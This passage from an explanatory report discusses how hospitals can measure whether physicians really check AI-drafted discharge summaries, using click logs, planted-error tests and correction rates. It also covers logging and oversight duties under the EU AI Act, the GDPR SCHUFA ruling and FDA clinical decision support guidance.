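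Acceptance was no more reliable. When physicians accepted the alert's suggestion of a blood test, they signed the order only 32.5% of the time. A log that recorded only the first click would have counted the unsigned orders as accepted advice too.

An experiment with 26 creative professionals shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the participants edited scripts with an AI that quoted research documents. In one version, coloured underlines showed how well each quote matched its source.

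| Average per person | Without underlines | With underlines |
|---|---|---|
| Times they hovered over a citation or quote | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Sources they opened | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Sources they viewed for less than 30 seconds | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Sources they viewed for 30 seconds or more | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Hovering rose sixfold, but the increases in opened sources and longer views were not significant. Almost all the extra hovering was over the underlines, which the other version didn't have, so some of it may have been the mouse passing over the text.

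The underlines seemed to direct attention well. People hovered over low-confidence quotes more often than high-confidence ones, and 79 of the 84 quotes with a medium or low confidence score were wrong. However, the study measured hovers and views, not whether people kept the wrong quotes out of their scripts.

A "checked" button next to each flag would have the same weakness. It would produce a tidy log, but a physician could click the button without opening the chart.

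### Testing the reviewer

Planted errors are a more direct test. The hospital puts wrong doses, dates or test results into a few drafts and counts how many the physician corrects, much as researchers once added known cancer cases to a screening service's normal work. Before the summary goes out, the software has to remove any planted error she missed.

Only some of the planted errors should be flagged, to show whether physicians still read the unmarked text. Flagging a few correct claims would show how readily physicians change them. The test also works for a design with only an overall score, since the auditor knows where each error is and can look for it in the signed version.

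Results for one person are imprecise. If a physician corrects 14 of 20 planted errors, her true correction rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. The hospital would do better to pool results across physicians and use them to judge the display or the department.

The results may also be too favourable, because planting errors makes them more common and so easier to find. Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and physicians who know about the tests may read more carefully.

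Correction rates avoid these problems because they use real errors. The auditor compares a sample of drafts with the charts and the signed versions, then counts how many wrong claims the physician corrected and how many right claims she changed. But finding enough errors takes a long time. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the detector flagged 18 of the 20 wrong claims along with 98 correct ones. At that rate, the auditor would have to check about 320 flagged claims to find 50 errors, which would take 13 hours at the pace of Chung and colleagues' clinicians. Finding 50 errors among unflagged claims would mean checking about 22,000 of them, or roughly 900 hours of work.

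The hospital can therefore use correction rates to check how physicians handle flagged errors, but planting errors is the only practical way to test how well they find the rest. To learn whether the flags help, the hospital could also run the detector on some drafts without displaying its flags, as Samal and colleagues did with their alert for the comparison group. The log would then show how many errors of the same kinds physicians correct without flags.

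Time spent is the easiest measure to record, but it can only rule out a check. Four seconds was too short if the physician had to search the chart for the apixaban order, but may have been enough if the order was next to the flag. Even four minutes would not prove that she had read the order, because she could have been on the phone.

### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies and users can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It doesn't specify whether the record should cover each claim or each document. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the minimum contents include the time of each use, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A log of flagged claims is much closer to that list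 than a log of overall scores.

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. A planted-error test would be good evidence of whether they can do this in practice, although the article doesn't require one.

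Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A checker for discharge summaries would probably fall under the later date if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Otherwise, it might not be high-risk.

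Hospitals can't yet look up what a compliant log should contain. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covered quality management. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a wrong dose could easily come to light after that.

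The amending regulation should make it easier to compare scores between groups, which may require sensitive data such as patients' ethnicity. It lets more companies and organisations use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Its examples of bias include risk-scoring tools that can wrongly keep certain groups from getting public permits or licences.

### When a score counts as the decision

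Under EU data protection law, a score can itself count as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to credit scores in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants might have no way to get an explanation, because the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA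 wouldn't have to disclose it.

A decision may therefore not count as human just because a person signed it. An auditor could use a score log to see how closely decisions follow the score. If loan officers refused 99% of applicants below a cut-off and approved 99% of those above it, they would seem to draw strongly on the score. However, the Court set no percentage, and a score log can't show what else the officers considered. A record of the evidence they opened and the reasons they gave would help, although clicks and stock reasons would be weak evidence here too.

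The judgment matters most for scores that rate people. A risk score for a discharge summary rates a document, so Article 22 probably wouldn't apply unless the score effectively determined something about the patient's care.

### What the FDA expects clinicians to be able to review

Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on the four criteria for this exemption. The fourth requires the software to be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

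The guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that software show relevant patient information and point out missing or unexpected data. It also recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and tested the software. The most important information should come first, with further detail available if clinicians want it, so that they aren't overloaded. A flag with the chart entry next to it fits this advice well, while "risk of error: 40%" on its own does not.

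Software that gives a risk score can still qualify for lighter regulation. One of the FDA's examples predicts the risk of future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for such software if clinicians can review the basis for the prediction. The rules would apply if the same software predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours, because clinicians would have too little time for that review. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), also lists software that sounds an alarm for sepsis as a device.

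The guidance is not binding. It concerns recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, so it may cover a flag on a drug dose but not one on a telephone number. The fourth criterion concerns only what clinicians are able to review, so software could meet it without recording whether the physician who signed for 5 mg of apixaban had opened the order for 2.5 mg.
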